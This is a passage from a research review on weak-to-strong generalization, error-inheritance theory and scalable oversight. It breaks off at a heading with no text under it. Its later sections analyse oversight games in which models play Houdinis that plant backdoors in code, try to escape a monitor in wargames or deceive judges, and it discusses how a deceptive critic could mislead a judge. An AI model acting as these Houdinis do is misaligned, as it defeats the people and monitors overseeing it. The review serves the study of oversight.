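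If the ability was already present before training, that would also explain the large gains from the low baseline. When easy examples elicit what a base model can already do, their difficulty should matter little. Once earlier training has elicited that ability, another hundred examples can only teach the student something new, which may be specific to their difficulty, or disrupt what it already does well. Kordi and colleagues saw such disruption on MATH. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions sharply lowered every student's score, so they replaced many of those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models. The style of the original solutions caused that drop, and some of the losses in distant bins may have a similar cause.

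Hase and colleagues included one model with assistant training, Llama-2-chat, and describe their results as consistent across models. A direct test would use the same questions and bins, train both a base model and its instruction-trained version on each bin, and hold back some questions from every bin to measure a ceiling. If only the instruction-trained version got worse on bins far from the one it was trained on, the baseline would explain most of the dispute.

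### A gradual fall, with no common breaking point

In Kordi and colleagues' results, the benefit of training usually shrinks as the difficulty gap between the training and test bins grows. MMLU-Pro comes closest to a sudden failure, deteriorating rapidly from bin 5, but the other datasets don't drop sharply at the same point, and on ARC training brings hardly any benefit.

Accuracy can fall below the untrained baseline without a sudden break in the trend. If the change in accuracy is +6, +3, 0 and −3 points over four bins, for example, it has declined at a constant rate. The bins also rank questions by difficulty without showing how far apart they are. Because each bin contains the same number of questions, two neighbouring bins near the hard end may differ more in β than two in the middle. An apparent sudden drop between them could therefore be a steady decline on the underlying scale of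 difficulty. To distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline, researchers would need to plot the change in accuracy against the difference in β.

### Reinforcement learning on problems the student cannot solve

Unlike fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning depends on the student finding some solutions itself. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples gave the largest gains and easy examples gave very little. This looks like the opposite of Sun and colleagues' result, but Pikus, Tiwari and Ye used GRPO, which learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed, as they often will on an easy problem, GRPO has no difference in success to learn from.

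If all of a student's attempts at a problem fail, there is also nothing to compare. A student that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of earning any reward in 16 tries. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) addresses this by rewriting hard problems into versions within the student's reach, then raising the difficulty as the student improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard training problems became solvable this way, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

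Gradually increasing the difficulty resembles bootstrapping, with harder problems taking the place of larger models, and it fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that training carries over best to problems of similar difficulty. It still requires correct answers to the hard problems, because the reward depends on checking the student's final answers. A developer with reliable labels only for easy problems would need an evaluator for the later stages, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments such an evaluator added very little on hard problems.

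## 2024 to 2026: Theories of which supervisor errors the student inherits

Students trained on weak labels usually copy some of their supervisor's mistakes and avoid others. If researchers knew in advance which mistakes a student would copy, they could predict how much weak supervision would hurt its performance without running every experiment. Since 2024, researchers have published several theories about which mistakes students copy, for models simple enough to analyse exactly.

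### Inherited and filtered error

Most of these theories use squared error. Each model answers a question with a number, and its error is the average squared difference from the correct number.

Suppose two questions are paraphrases, and the correct answer to both is 10. The student learned in pre-training that they mean the same thing, so it always gives them the same answer. The supervisor treats them as unrelated and answers 14 and 10. The student can't match both labels with one answer, so it learns to answer 12, which minimizes the squared error.

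The supervisor's errors on the two paraphrases, +4 and 0, are the sum of a shared part (+2 and +2) and an opposing part (+2 and −2). The student can reproduce the shared part, so it inherits that error. The student can't reproduce the opposing part without giving the paraphrases different answers, so training filters that part out. The supervisor's mean squared error of 8 splits into 4 inherited and 4 filtered out.

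The split holds much more generally. Let *f* be the correct function from questions to answers and *w* the supervisor's function. Let P(*g*) be the function closest to *g* among those the student can represent, and suppose that these functions form a linear space, so that adding two of them or rescaling one gives another. With unlimited weak labels, the student learns P(*w*). With unlimited correct labels, it learns P(*f*), which is the ceiling. The difference between the two is

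P(*w*) − P(*f*) = P(*w* − *f*)

which is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The ceiling model's own error, *f* − P(*f*), is at right angles to every function in the student's space, so the squares add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

student error = ceiling error + inherited error

In squared error, then, the shortfall is exactly the inherited error, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

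PGR = 1 − inherited error / (supervisor error − ceiling error)

The table applies this to three invented supervisors of a student whose ceiling is perfect, with an error of 0.

| Supervisor | Inherited | Filtered | Supervisor error | PGR | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.89 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 5 |

Replacing A with B or C widens the gap by the same amount, from 5 to 9. With B, PGR rises, but the student is no better than before because it can't learn any of the additional error. With C, it can learn all of it, and the shortfall grows fivefold. This would help explain why weak labels with the same error rate led to such different PGRs in OpenAI's tests.

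If a human supervisor had a consistent misconception, any student able to represent it would inherit it. OpenAI's experiment with hints is an extreme case, because the hints made every weak label easy to represent.

A stronger student that can represent everything a smaller student can, and more, has a lower ceiling error but inherits at least as much error from the same supervisor. Suppose the supervisor's error is 6. A small student with a ceiling error of 3 and an inherited error of 1 has a total error of 4. A large student with a ceiling error of 0 and an inherited error of 2 has a total error of 2. The large student's total error is lower and PGR is about 0.67 for both, but the large student's shortfall from its ceiling is twice as large.

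This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But a network with billions of parameters can represent almost any set of labels, so the limit must come from what it learns easily after pre-training. Better pre-training could make the task easier to learn and the supervisor's mistakes harder to learn.

### Disagreement and gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* turns the filtered part into something that researchers can measure without correct labels. Its main theorem is

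supervisor error − student error ≥ disagreement

where disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. In the example with the paraphrases, the student improves on its supervisor by 8 − 4 = 4, and the disagreement is also 4.

The theorem assumes squared error and a student that finds the best possible fit to unlimited weak labels. The functions the student can learn must include the correct one and form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when fine-tuning changes only a linear final layer. It doesn't matter how the supervisor learned.

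The proof is geometric. The student ends up at the point in its set closest to the supervisor, and the correct function is also in the set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards the correct function would stay within the set and bring the student closer to the supervisor, but the student is already at the closest point. The squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. In a linear space, it equals the sum.

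A second version of the theorem covers a student that can only come within ε of the correct function and is trained on only *n* weak labels. Its guarantee is weaker by terms proportional to √ε and *n*^(−1/4). These terms shrink slowly; reducing the second tenfold takes 10,000 times as many labels.

The paper tests the relation on artificial data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews, and describes the gain as closely matching the disagreement. The relation also roughly held in artificial tests where the set of functions wasn't convex. On the molecular data, however, with eight supervisors and three datasets, the student's error was always higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement, so the students gained less than the ideal theorem guarantees. On one dataset, ESOL, that difference was negative for half of the supervisors, a value the student's squared error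 can't take.

Disagreement also doesn't show which model is right, so a developer can't establish a gain from unlabelled data alone. When the researchers swapped the roles so that the better network supervised the worse one, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. An eight-layer student also did worse than its two-layer supervisor when both were pre-trained on very little data, because the smaller network had learned the better representation.

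The molecular results also show how a student's error changes as its supervisor gets smaller. The student was always MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules. Its supervisors were much smaller transformers that differed in hidden size, the number of values they use to represent each part of the input. The table gives the student's squared error, averaged over three ways of splitting the data.

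| Supervisor's hidden size | ESOL | FreeSolv | Lipop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.39 | 4.78 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 1.52 | 3.84 | 1.14 |
| 48 | 1.46 | 4.52 | 1.13 |
| 32 | 1.66 | 5.00 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 1.63 | 6.59 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 7.36 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 3.44 | 9.51 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 3.42 | 10.45 | 1.24 |

The same student and the same range of supervisor sizes produced three quite different error curves. On Lipop, the error rises by only about 16% across the range. On FreeSolv, it more than doubles, mostly in steady steps. On ESOL, it rises slowly as the supervisor's hidden size shrinks to 16, then nearly doubles at 12, a jump much larger than the variation between data splits. Measurements that stopped at 16 would have given little warning of this jump. The ESOL supervisors may have become abruptly worse at that point, or the student may have inherited more of their error.

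### Predicting the loss from internal representations

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, deal with students that can fit any set of labels. They divide each model's internal representation into a principal part, made up of patterns that a sample of the data captures reliably, and a remainder. Under certain conditions on the remainder, they prove that only the principal part affects answers to new questions. The squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's is then approximately

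‖P_s (I − P_w) *y*‖² / *n*

Here *y* is the list of correct answers to the *n* questions in the student's training set. P_w keeps the part of *y* that the supervisor can express through its principal representation, so (I − P_w) *y* is the part it cannot express. P_s then keeps whatever the student can express of that remainder, so the loss comes from the part of *y* that the student could have learned but the supervisor could not.

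In one example, the correct answers have mean 0 and variance 1. The student's representation contains the correct answer, while the supervisor's contains a noisy version that is 60% signal. The supervisor does best by shrinking its estimates toward 0, so its labels are 0.6 times the correct answer plus some noise. The student learns the factor of 0.6 but not the noise, because the noise is unrelated to anything in its principal representation.

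The supervisor's error is 0.16 from hedging plus 0.24 from noise, or 0.40 in total. The student inherits only the 0.16, so PGR is 0.6. For other noise levels, the student's error is the square of the supervisor's:

| Supervisor error | Student error | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 |

Ceiling performance is perfect in this setting, so the student's error equals its shortfall from the ceiling. This error grows smoothly and faster than the capability gap, and researchers could predict it at wide gaps from measurements at a few narrow gaps.

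The curve has a different shape if the task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the correct answer is above 0. With 60% signal, the supervisor is right about 78% of the time. The student's answer is 0.6 times the correct number, which has the right sign, so the student is almost always right and PGR is close to 1. With 10% signal, the supervisor is right only about 60% of the time, but a student with enough weak labels still gets nearly every sign right. Recovery measured by accuracy therefore stays nearly perfect until the signal is gone, then drops sharply because the student can only guess, even though the squared error rises smoothly. With a limited number of labels, accuracy would start to fall sooner and less abruptly.

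In this example, the student also reproduces its supervisor's labels almost perfectly on the training questions, including the noise. It fits the noise using parts of its representation that don't affect its answers to new questions, so the overfitting is harmless. OpenAI's students, by contrast, lost accuracy on new questions as they overfitted. In Xue and colleagues' terms, the students' principal representations must have been able to express some of their supervisors' mistakes.

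The formula requires the correct answers *y*, so Xue and colleagues also derive a measure that doesn't. It is the size of P_s (I − P_w) for the least favourable set of answers, and it depends only on the two models' representations of the questions. They tested it in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors:

| Student | Supervisors | Datasets | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
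| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | 3 molecular | final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | 2 from ETHICS | final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA | whole model |

The measure correlated strongly with the students' errors in all three settings, including the last, where training changes the whole model and the theory doesn't strictly apply. It also predicted results better than supervisor size did. Some small molecular models pre-trained for longer were better supervisors than larger ones. On Cosmos QA, excluding the largest supervisors, size predicted the student's error poorly, while the measure still tracked it.

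Because these correlations are between rankings, they show that the measure can help a developer choose among supervisors, but not that it can predict how many points a student will lose. The measure's ranking also depends partly on two adjustable parameters, which set where the principal part ends and how strongly training restrains the model. The student stayed the same within each setting, so the tests don't show whether the measure would predict what happens as students get stronger.

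### How similar the two models' errors are

Goel and colleagues compare answers instead of internal representations, so their method also works for models whose internals are not public. Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

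similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance would predict, and a negative value means they overlap less.

Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, makes two changes. It counts two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Comparing only their top choices would count this as a complete disagreement, although both models are almost undecided. CAPA counts it as about half an agreement, because the models would match about half the time if each picked an option at random with those probabilities.

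One study measured the similarity between each supervisor and its student before weak-to-strong training, then trained the student on the supervisor's labels with OpenAI's confidence loss. Students that were less similar to their supervisors tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks.

Much of this correlation arises because an untrained student that does badly on a task has a lot of room to improve and also gives very different answers from a supervisor trained for the task. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but at that strength similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

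The average results over the 180 training runs were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
| Either supervisor or ceiling model correct | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. The last row is the ceiling that Goel and colleagues propose for a student that makes full use of its supervisor's knowledge.

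To find the source of the gains, they divided the test questions according to which models answered correctly. They credit elicitation for the students' 71.9% accuracy on questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. When only the supervisor was right, students were 42.2% accurate, and they attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of the 42.2% may be luck, because two copies of one model trained on different labels will also differ on borderline questions. Training a second ceiling model on other correct labels would show how often that happens.

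The squared-error theory, in which a student can never beat its ceiling, does not cover any knowledge that the supervisor passes on. It assumes that the ceiling model is trained on unlimited correct labels. With limited labels, the ceiling model can fail to learn information that the supervisor's labels contain.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They used 130 models' answers to two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BBH, and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

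If the trend continues, future supervisors and students may share more blind spots, and students would then inherit more of their supervisors' errors. The evidence is indirect, because the comparison was between models of similar ability rather than across a capability gap. The comparison also left out human supervisors, whose mistakes may be of a different kind, though Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

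### When the student's error falls faster than the supervisor's

In many machine-learning systems, error falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern known as a scaling law. If error is proportional to *n*^(−1/3), where *n* is the number of training examples, a thousand times as many examples reduce it tenfold, and if it is proportional to *n*^(−2/3), they reduce it a hundredfold. A student that improved on its supervisor only by a constant factor would have the same exponent as the supervisor.

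In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask when the student can have a better scaling exponent than the supervisor. Each model computes fixed random features of the input and learns only how to weight them. A penalty on large weights, called ridge regularization, limits how closely the model fits its labels. The supervisor learns from *n* noisy ground-truth labels, and the student learns only from the supervisor's answers on new inputs.

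Whether the student inherits the supervisor's errors depends on their source. If the supervisor's main problem is that it fitted noise in its training labels, a student with the right size and regularization penalty can always get a better exponent, meaning its error falls faster as labels are added. The noise mostly affects fine detail, which a student with a stronger penalty ignores while keeping the broad pattern. In one simulation, adding correct labels didn't reduce the supervisor's error at all, but the student's error fell at the best rate possible for the task.

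If the supervisor's main problem is that it is too simple, the student can improve on it only if the student has more features and the task is fairly smooth. If the supervisor already has the best size and penalty, no student can improve on its exponent, though a student might still do better by a constant factor.

In every case where the exponent improves, the student fits less detail than its supervisor. When weak labels are unlimited, the student even needs fewer features than the supervisor. Much of this theory therefore explains how a well-restrained student corrects a badly tuned supervisor, which doesn't require the student to be more capable. Ildiz and colleagues (2025) had earlier found no improvement in the exponent for linear regression without a penalty.

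A better exponent means that the student's error rises faster as the supervisor gets weaker. For some tasks, the theory allows exponents of 1/3 for the supervisor and 2/3 for the student. Cutting the supervisor's data to a thousandth then multiplies its error by ten and the student's by a hundred, provided the student's settings scale as the theory requires. The student's error therefore scales as the square of the supervisor's, as in Xue and colleagues' example, which also means that recovery declines smoothly as the gap widens.

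Extrapolating from a smooth power law can still be misleading. In Wu and colleagues' formulas, the error is a sum of terms with different exponents, and the term that shrinks most slowly dominates only with enough data. Suppose a student's error is 100/*n* + 0.1/*n*^(1/3). At 1,000 examples, the terms are 0.1 and 0.01, so the error appears to fall almost in proportion to 1/*n*. At a million examples, they are 0.0001 and 0.001, and the slower term makes up most of the error. A line fitted to the small experiments would predict far too small an error at the larger scale.

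### How more weak labels can remove the gain

Training a student on more weak labels can teach it more of its supervisor's mistakes, whereas more correct labels normally help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* isolates this effect by using the same kind of linear model for supervisor and student and training both in the same way, without a regularization penalty or early stopping. The student's only advantage is that it is trained on a limited number of weak labels.

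If the model has *p* adjustable weights and the student sees fewer than *p* weak labels, many sets of weights fit those labels perfectly. Training picks the smallest set, which leaves out part of what the supervisor learned. The student gains if the part left out is mostly noise and loses if it is mostly signal. These invented figures are for a supervisor with an error of 10:

| Weak labels | Signal missed | Noise inherited | Student error |
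|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With 100 labels, the student is worse than its supervisor because it has learned too little. With 1,000 labels it is better than the supervisor, but with 10,000 it reproduces the supervisor exactly.

The number of labels with which the student can outperform its supervisor depends on how noisy the supervisor's own training labels were and how unevenly the inputs vary. When a few directions account for most of the variation, the student may do better only within one or two ranges of label counts. When the variation is more even, it can do better with any number of labels below *p*.

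The paper also considers a student with more random features than its supervisor. When the number of weak labels is the main restriction, the gain again exists only within a limited range. If the main restriction is instead the number of features, the student has to exceed a certain width to gain anything, and more weak labels help.

Wu and colleagues' results are more favourable to large amounts of weak data. With a well-chosen penalty, more labels generally help, because the penalty keeps the student from copying the noise. More labels do harm in the linear model because nothing in it prevents that copying. In practice, a developer would have to choose the penalty or the number of labels without correct answers to compare against, which is also what makes it difficult to decide when to stop training.

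The best number of labels changes with the supervisor, so an experiment that gives every student the same number may overstate how much recovery falls as the supervisor gets weaker. A different number could have prevented some of that loss.

### Possible curves and doubtful assumptions

| Theory | How the loss can grow as the gap widens | Assumption that fits language models least well |
|---|---|---|
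| Inherited and filtered error | smoothly, suddenly or with no usable trend | fine-tuning chooses from a fixed linear space |
| Xue and colleagues' example | smoothly in squared error, suddenly in accuracy | the supervisor's noise is unrelated to what the student has learned |
| Wu and colleagues | smoothly, with slopes that can change | features are random and stay fixed |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | gradually, with the gain reaching zero at a threshold | no penalty or early stopping |

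The basic split into inherited and filtered error doesn't determine how the inherited part grows as supervisors weaken, so it allows any kind of curve. The more specific theories do determine this, but only by adding assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes. The thresholds in the last row mark where the student stops beating its supervisor, and the student's error can pass through that point without a jump. A separate theorem from 2026 does contain an abrupt change, but it occurs as the amount of student pre-training varies.

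Fine-tuning changes a language model's internal representation along with its answers, so fixed features describe it poorly. Xue and colleagues argue that the changes are often small enough for a linear approximation to work, and their results with Qwen-7B give this some support. A student that trains for longer, or by reinforcement learning, may change its representation more, and could then represent mistakes that it would otherwise have filtered out.

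Squared error is also unusual for language models. They mostly train on cross-entropy, and researchers often score them by accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* extends the disagreement relation to differences between probability distributions, but accuracy remains harder to analyse. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) developed a theory for classification in which students use similar examples to correct a wrong label. Xue and colleagues object that the theory explains correction only in students that fail to fit the wrong labels, whereas large networks can fit them and still answer new questions correctly.

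Extrapolation depends most on the assumption that noise in the supervisor's labels is unrelated to anything the student has learned. A language model pretrained on human writing has learned common misconceptions, flattering answers and arguments that sound better than they are. If human supervisors make these mistakes more often on harder work, a capable student could represent nearly all of the additional error. The shortfall would then grow as it did with supervisor C, even if accuracy at narrow gaps had resembled the results with supervisor B.

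## 2025 to 2026: Weak judges overseeing stronger systems

A weak supervisor can also judge a stronger system's work instead of labelling data for it. The supervisor reads an answer, a program or an argument and gives a verdict, and success depends on whether the verdict is right. A student trained on weak labels may avoid copying some of their mistakes, but nothing similar corrects a wrong verdict, so if the judge approves a program with a hidden fault, the program goes into use with that fault.

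When no student model is trained on the judge's verdicts, there is no student score, so researchers can't compute PGR. They instead report how often the judge is right, or how often it catches a system trying to get past it. Scalable oversight methods help the judge, for example by having a second strong model criticise the answer.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. They had language models play both roles, recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini, and used the results to give every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

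P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard that is 400 points behind has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. At 800 points behind, the chance is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

These are ratings in one particular game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They assume that a model's game rating depends on its general rating *g* in three stages. Below a threshold *g*₁, the model can't really play, and its game rating stays at a low plateau *r*₁. Above a second threshold *g*₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, as with two experts at tic-tac-toe, and the rating is flat again. In between, it rises in a straight line:

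game rating = *r*₁ + α × (*g* − *g*₁)

They tested this on a simple counting game in which players take turns removing one to four of 21 tokens, and whoever takes the last one wins. The perfect strategy is to always leave a multiple of five. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed both plateaus and the rise between them, though some of the weaker models deviated from this pattern.

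The slope α determines how much a general gap matters. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini have equal game ratings, and a new Houdini arrives with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Houdini's slope | Guard's deficit in the game | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 24% |
| 1 | 400 | 9% |
| 2 | 800 | 1% |

If the gap widens because the Guard gets weaker, the result depends on the Guard's slope instead. With a slope of 1.5, a Guard 400 general points weaker loses 600 game points, which lowers its chance of winning to about 3%. As with training on weak labels, the effect of a wider gap depends on which side changed.

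### Four games with different slopes

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. In Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates villagers at night, while the five villagers, who are the Guards, discuss and vote each day on whom to remove. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers over three rounds, and the Guard judges the debate and picks an answer. In backdoor code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input, and the Guard has to flag it. In wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

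| Game | Guard's rating as general capability rises | Houdini's rating as general capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than the Houdini's | rises |
| Debate | rises | flat |
| Backdoor code | rises slightly | rises steeply |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat |

The debate result is encouraging for oversight, because more capable debaters did not mislead judges more often. Backdoor code looks worst, but its slope is steep because more capable Houdinis produce working backdoors more often. Many attempts fail because the altered program doesn't work as intended. Guards caught working backdoors about as often whichever model had written them.

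### Nested oversight

A Guard that is too weak to oversee a very capable system might still oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It resembles the bootstrapping chain on chess puzzles, except that each model checks the next one instead of labelling its training data.

Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated this product for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and took the number that gave the highest result. When both slopes are 1, the formula for *n* equal steps is

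P(*n*) = (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*)

where *D* is the total general gap and *A* is the Guard's advantage in the game over a Houdini of the same general rating. For an invented game with *D* = 800 and *A* = 400, it gives:

| Steps | General gap per step | Chance at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 267 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
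| 4 | 200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 80 | 86.3% | 23.0% |

Four steps are best here because fewer would leave too wide a gap at each step, and with more, the small risks at each step would add up to a larger one. Using four steps more than triples the Guard's chance of success, but oversight still fails two times out of three. If the total gap were only 400, two steps would be best, with a 58% chance of success.

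Whether nesting helps depends on the Guard's advantage. Without one, the Guard is the underdog at every step, so a gap of 400 points gives a 9% chance of success with one step but only about 6% with two. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general gap.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when the overseer is 400 Elo points weaker in general capability than the system it oversees, nested oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in debate, 10.0% in backdoor code and 9.4% in wargames, even with the best number of steps. These rates generally fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

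The debate figure is hard to compare with the others because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. A 51.7% success rate would be barely better than guessing if it came from a single step, but if it came from two, each verdict would have to be more reliable than that, since two guesses in a row are both right only 25% of the time. The wargames figure probably reflects the game more than the capability gap. More capable Houdinis barely do better there, so the starting Guard must already lose most games to a Houdini of its own level.

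### How much of the smooth curve comes from the model

The models in these experiments had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. The estimates for a 400-point gap therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the measurements, and they assume that the lines never plateau.

This makes a large difference in backdoor code. Even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest Guards, so a 10% success rate for Guards is far outside the results the experiment recorded. The extrapolation may also be too pessimistic. If Houdinis improve only by producing working backdoors more often, and not by hiding them better, their rating has to level off once nearly all of their backdoors work.

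The smoothness is mostly an assumption. The Elo formula turns any rating difference into a smooth curve, and a straight line between ratings adds no breaks. A very steep line could produce something close to a sudden failure. With a Houdini slope of 5, 100 general points would cut an even chance to about 5%. But if judges lost their ability to follow an argument somewhere above the tested range, a line fitted within that range would miss it.

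The measurements also cover only single steps. Multiplying the chances of success assumes that the steps are independent, but a Houdini that slips through one check would become the next Guard. Nested oversight of real systems could also fail in ways that no single game reveals. In addition, Engels and colleagues prompted their Houdinis to deceive rather than training them to do it. The slopes are evidence that some oversight tasks hold up better than others as capability grows, but the success rates at 400 are closer to worked examples than to measurements.

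### When a critic helps

Engels and colleagues' games pit the judge against the strong system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead gives the judge a strong critic to help it. A strong model answers a question and defends its answer. The critic, played by the same model, then says whether it agrees and why. The weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic.

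The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the answer for themselves.

| Strong model → judge | Gap in solo accuracy (points) | Gain from the critic (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
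|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B → Qwen3.5 35B, code | 8.5 | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 50.0 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5, puzzles | 31.7 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B → gpt-oss 20B, code | 8.7 | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B → Qwen3 4B, code | 13.2 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gap in solo accuracy doesn't explain which judges benefited from a critic. The gap is almost the same for the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, yet the critic helped one judge a lot and the other hardly at all. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the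 critic's claims instead of testing them. Because there were only five pairs and the two conditions failed together, the data can't show whether either would be enough alone.

Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, they approved wrong answers at a rate 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy, without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of this effect, and later rebuttals changed little.

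### Changing only the judge

Each of those five comparisons uses one strong model and one judge, so none shows what happens as the gap grows. Elasky and colleagues varied the gap in a further test on the programming problems by keeping the transcripts from the 122-billion-parameter model and replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with one as large as the debaters. They also repeated the test with a simpler prompt for the judge. The scores are macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

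| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| 122B | original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| 35B | simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| 122B | simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

Under consultancy with the original prompt, using the weaker judge lowered the score by 11.3 points, compared with 0.4 points with a critic. The simpler prompt reduces the drop under consultancy to 4.6 points, so more than half of the apparent effect of the gap came from how the researchers had instructed the smaller judge. The debate scores hardly change in any of the four rows.

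Scalable oversight aims for a flat line like this, but the judge achieved it by relying on a stronger model. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. Elasky and colleagues let the critic take whichever side it believed, and a deceptive critic might produce a very different curve.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, rely on the stronger models even more. Two models that disagree about a question look for the point causing their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the discussion. Across 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method, 57.0% after reading independent arguments from the two models, and 49.2% after an ordinary debate. Picking one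 of the two answers at random would give 50%, so debate did not help these judges on average.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge for one pair of strong models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with cooperative resolution than with debate, while stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. These differences compare cooperation only with debate, so they don't show that cooperation made strong judges less accurate than they would have been alone.

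The trend is also not fully consistent. Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges separately on each dataset, so the weakest judge was not always the same model. On GPQA, the small model Gemma 3 4B did slightly better alone than GPT-4o mini, yet it scored 15.9 points higher with cooperation than with debate, compared with 3.6 points higher for GPT-4o mini.

Cooperation between strong models suits weak judges because it leaves them little to decide. The strong models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, even when it was wrong. On the hardest dataset, Humanity's Last Exam, judges who read GPT-4o and Claude's joint discussion were right about 38% of the time, while those who read independent arguments from the same two models were right 57 or 58% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the strong models are honest, which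 is a large assumption for a method of oversight.

### People as judges

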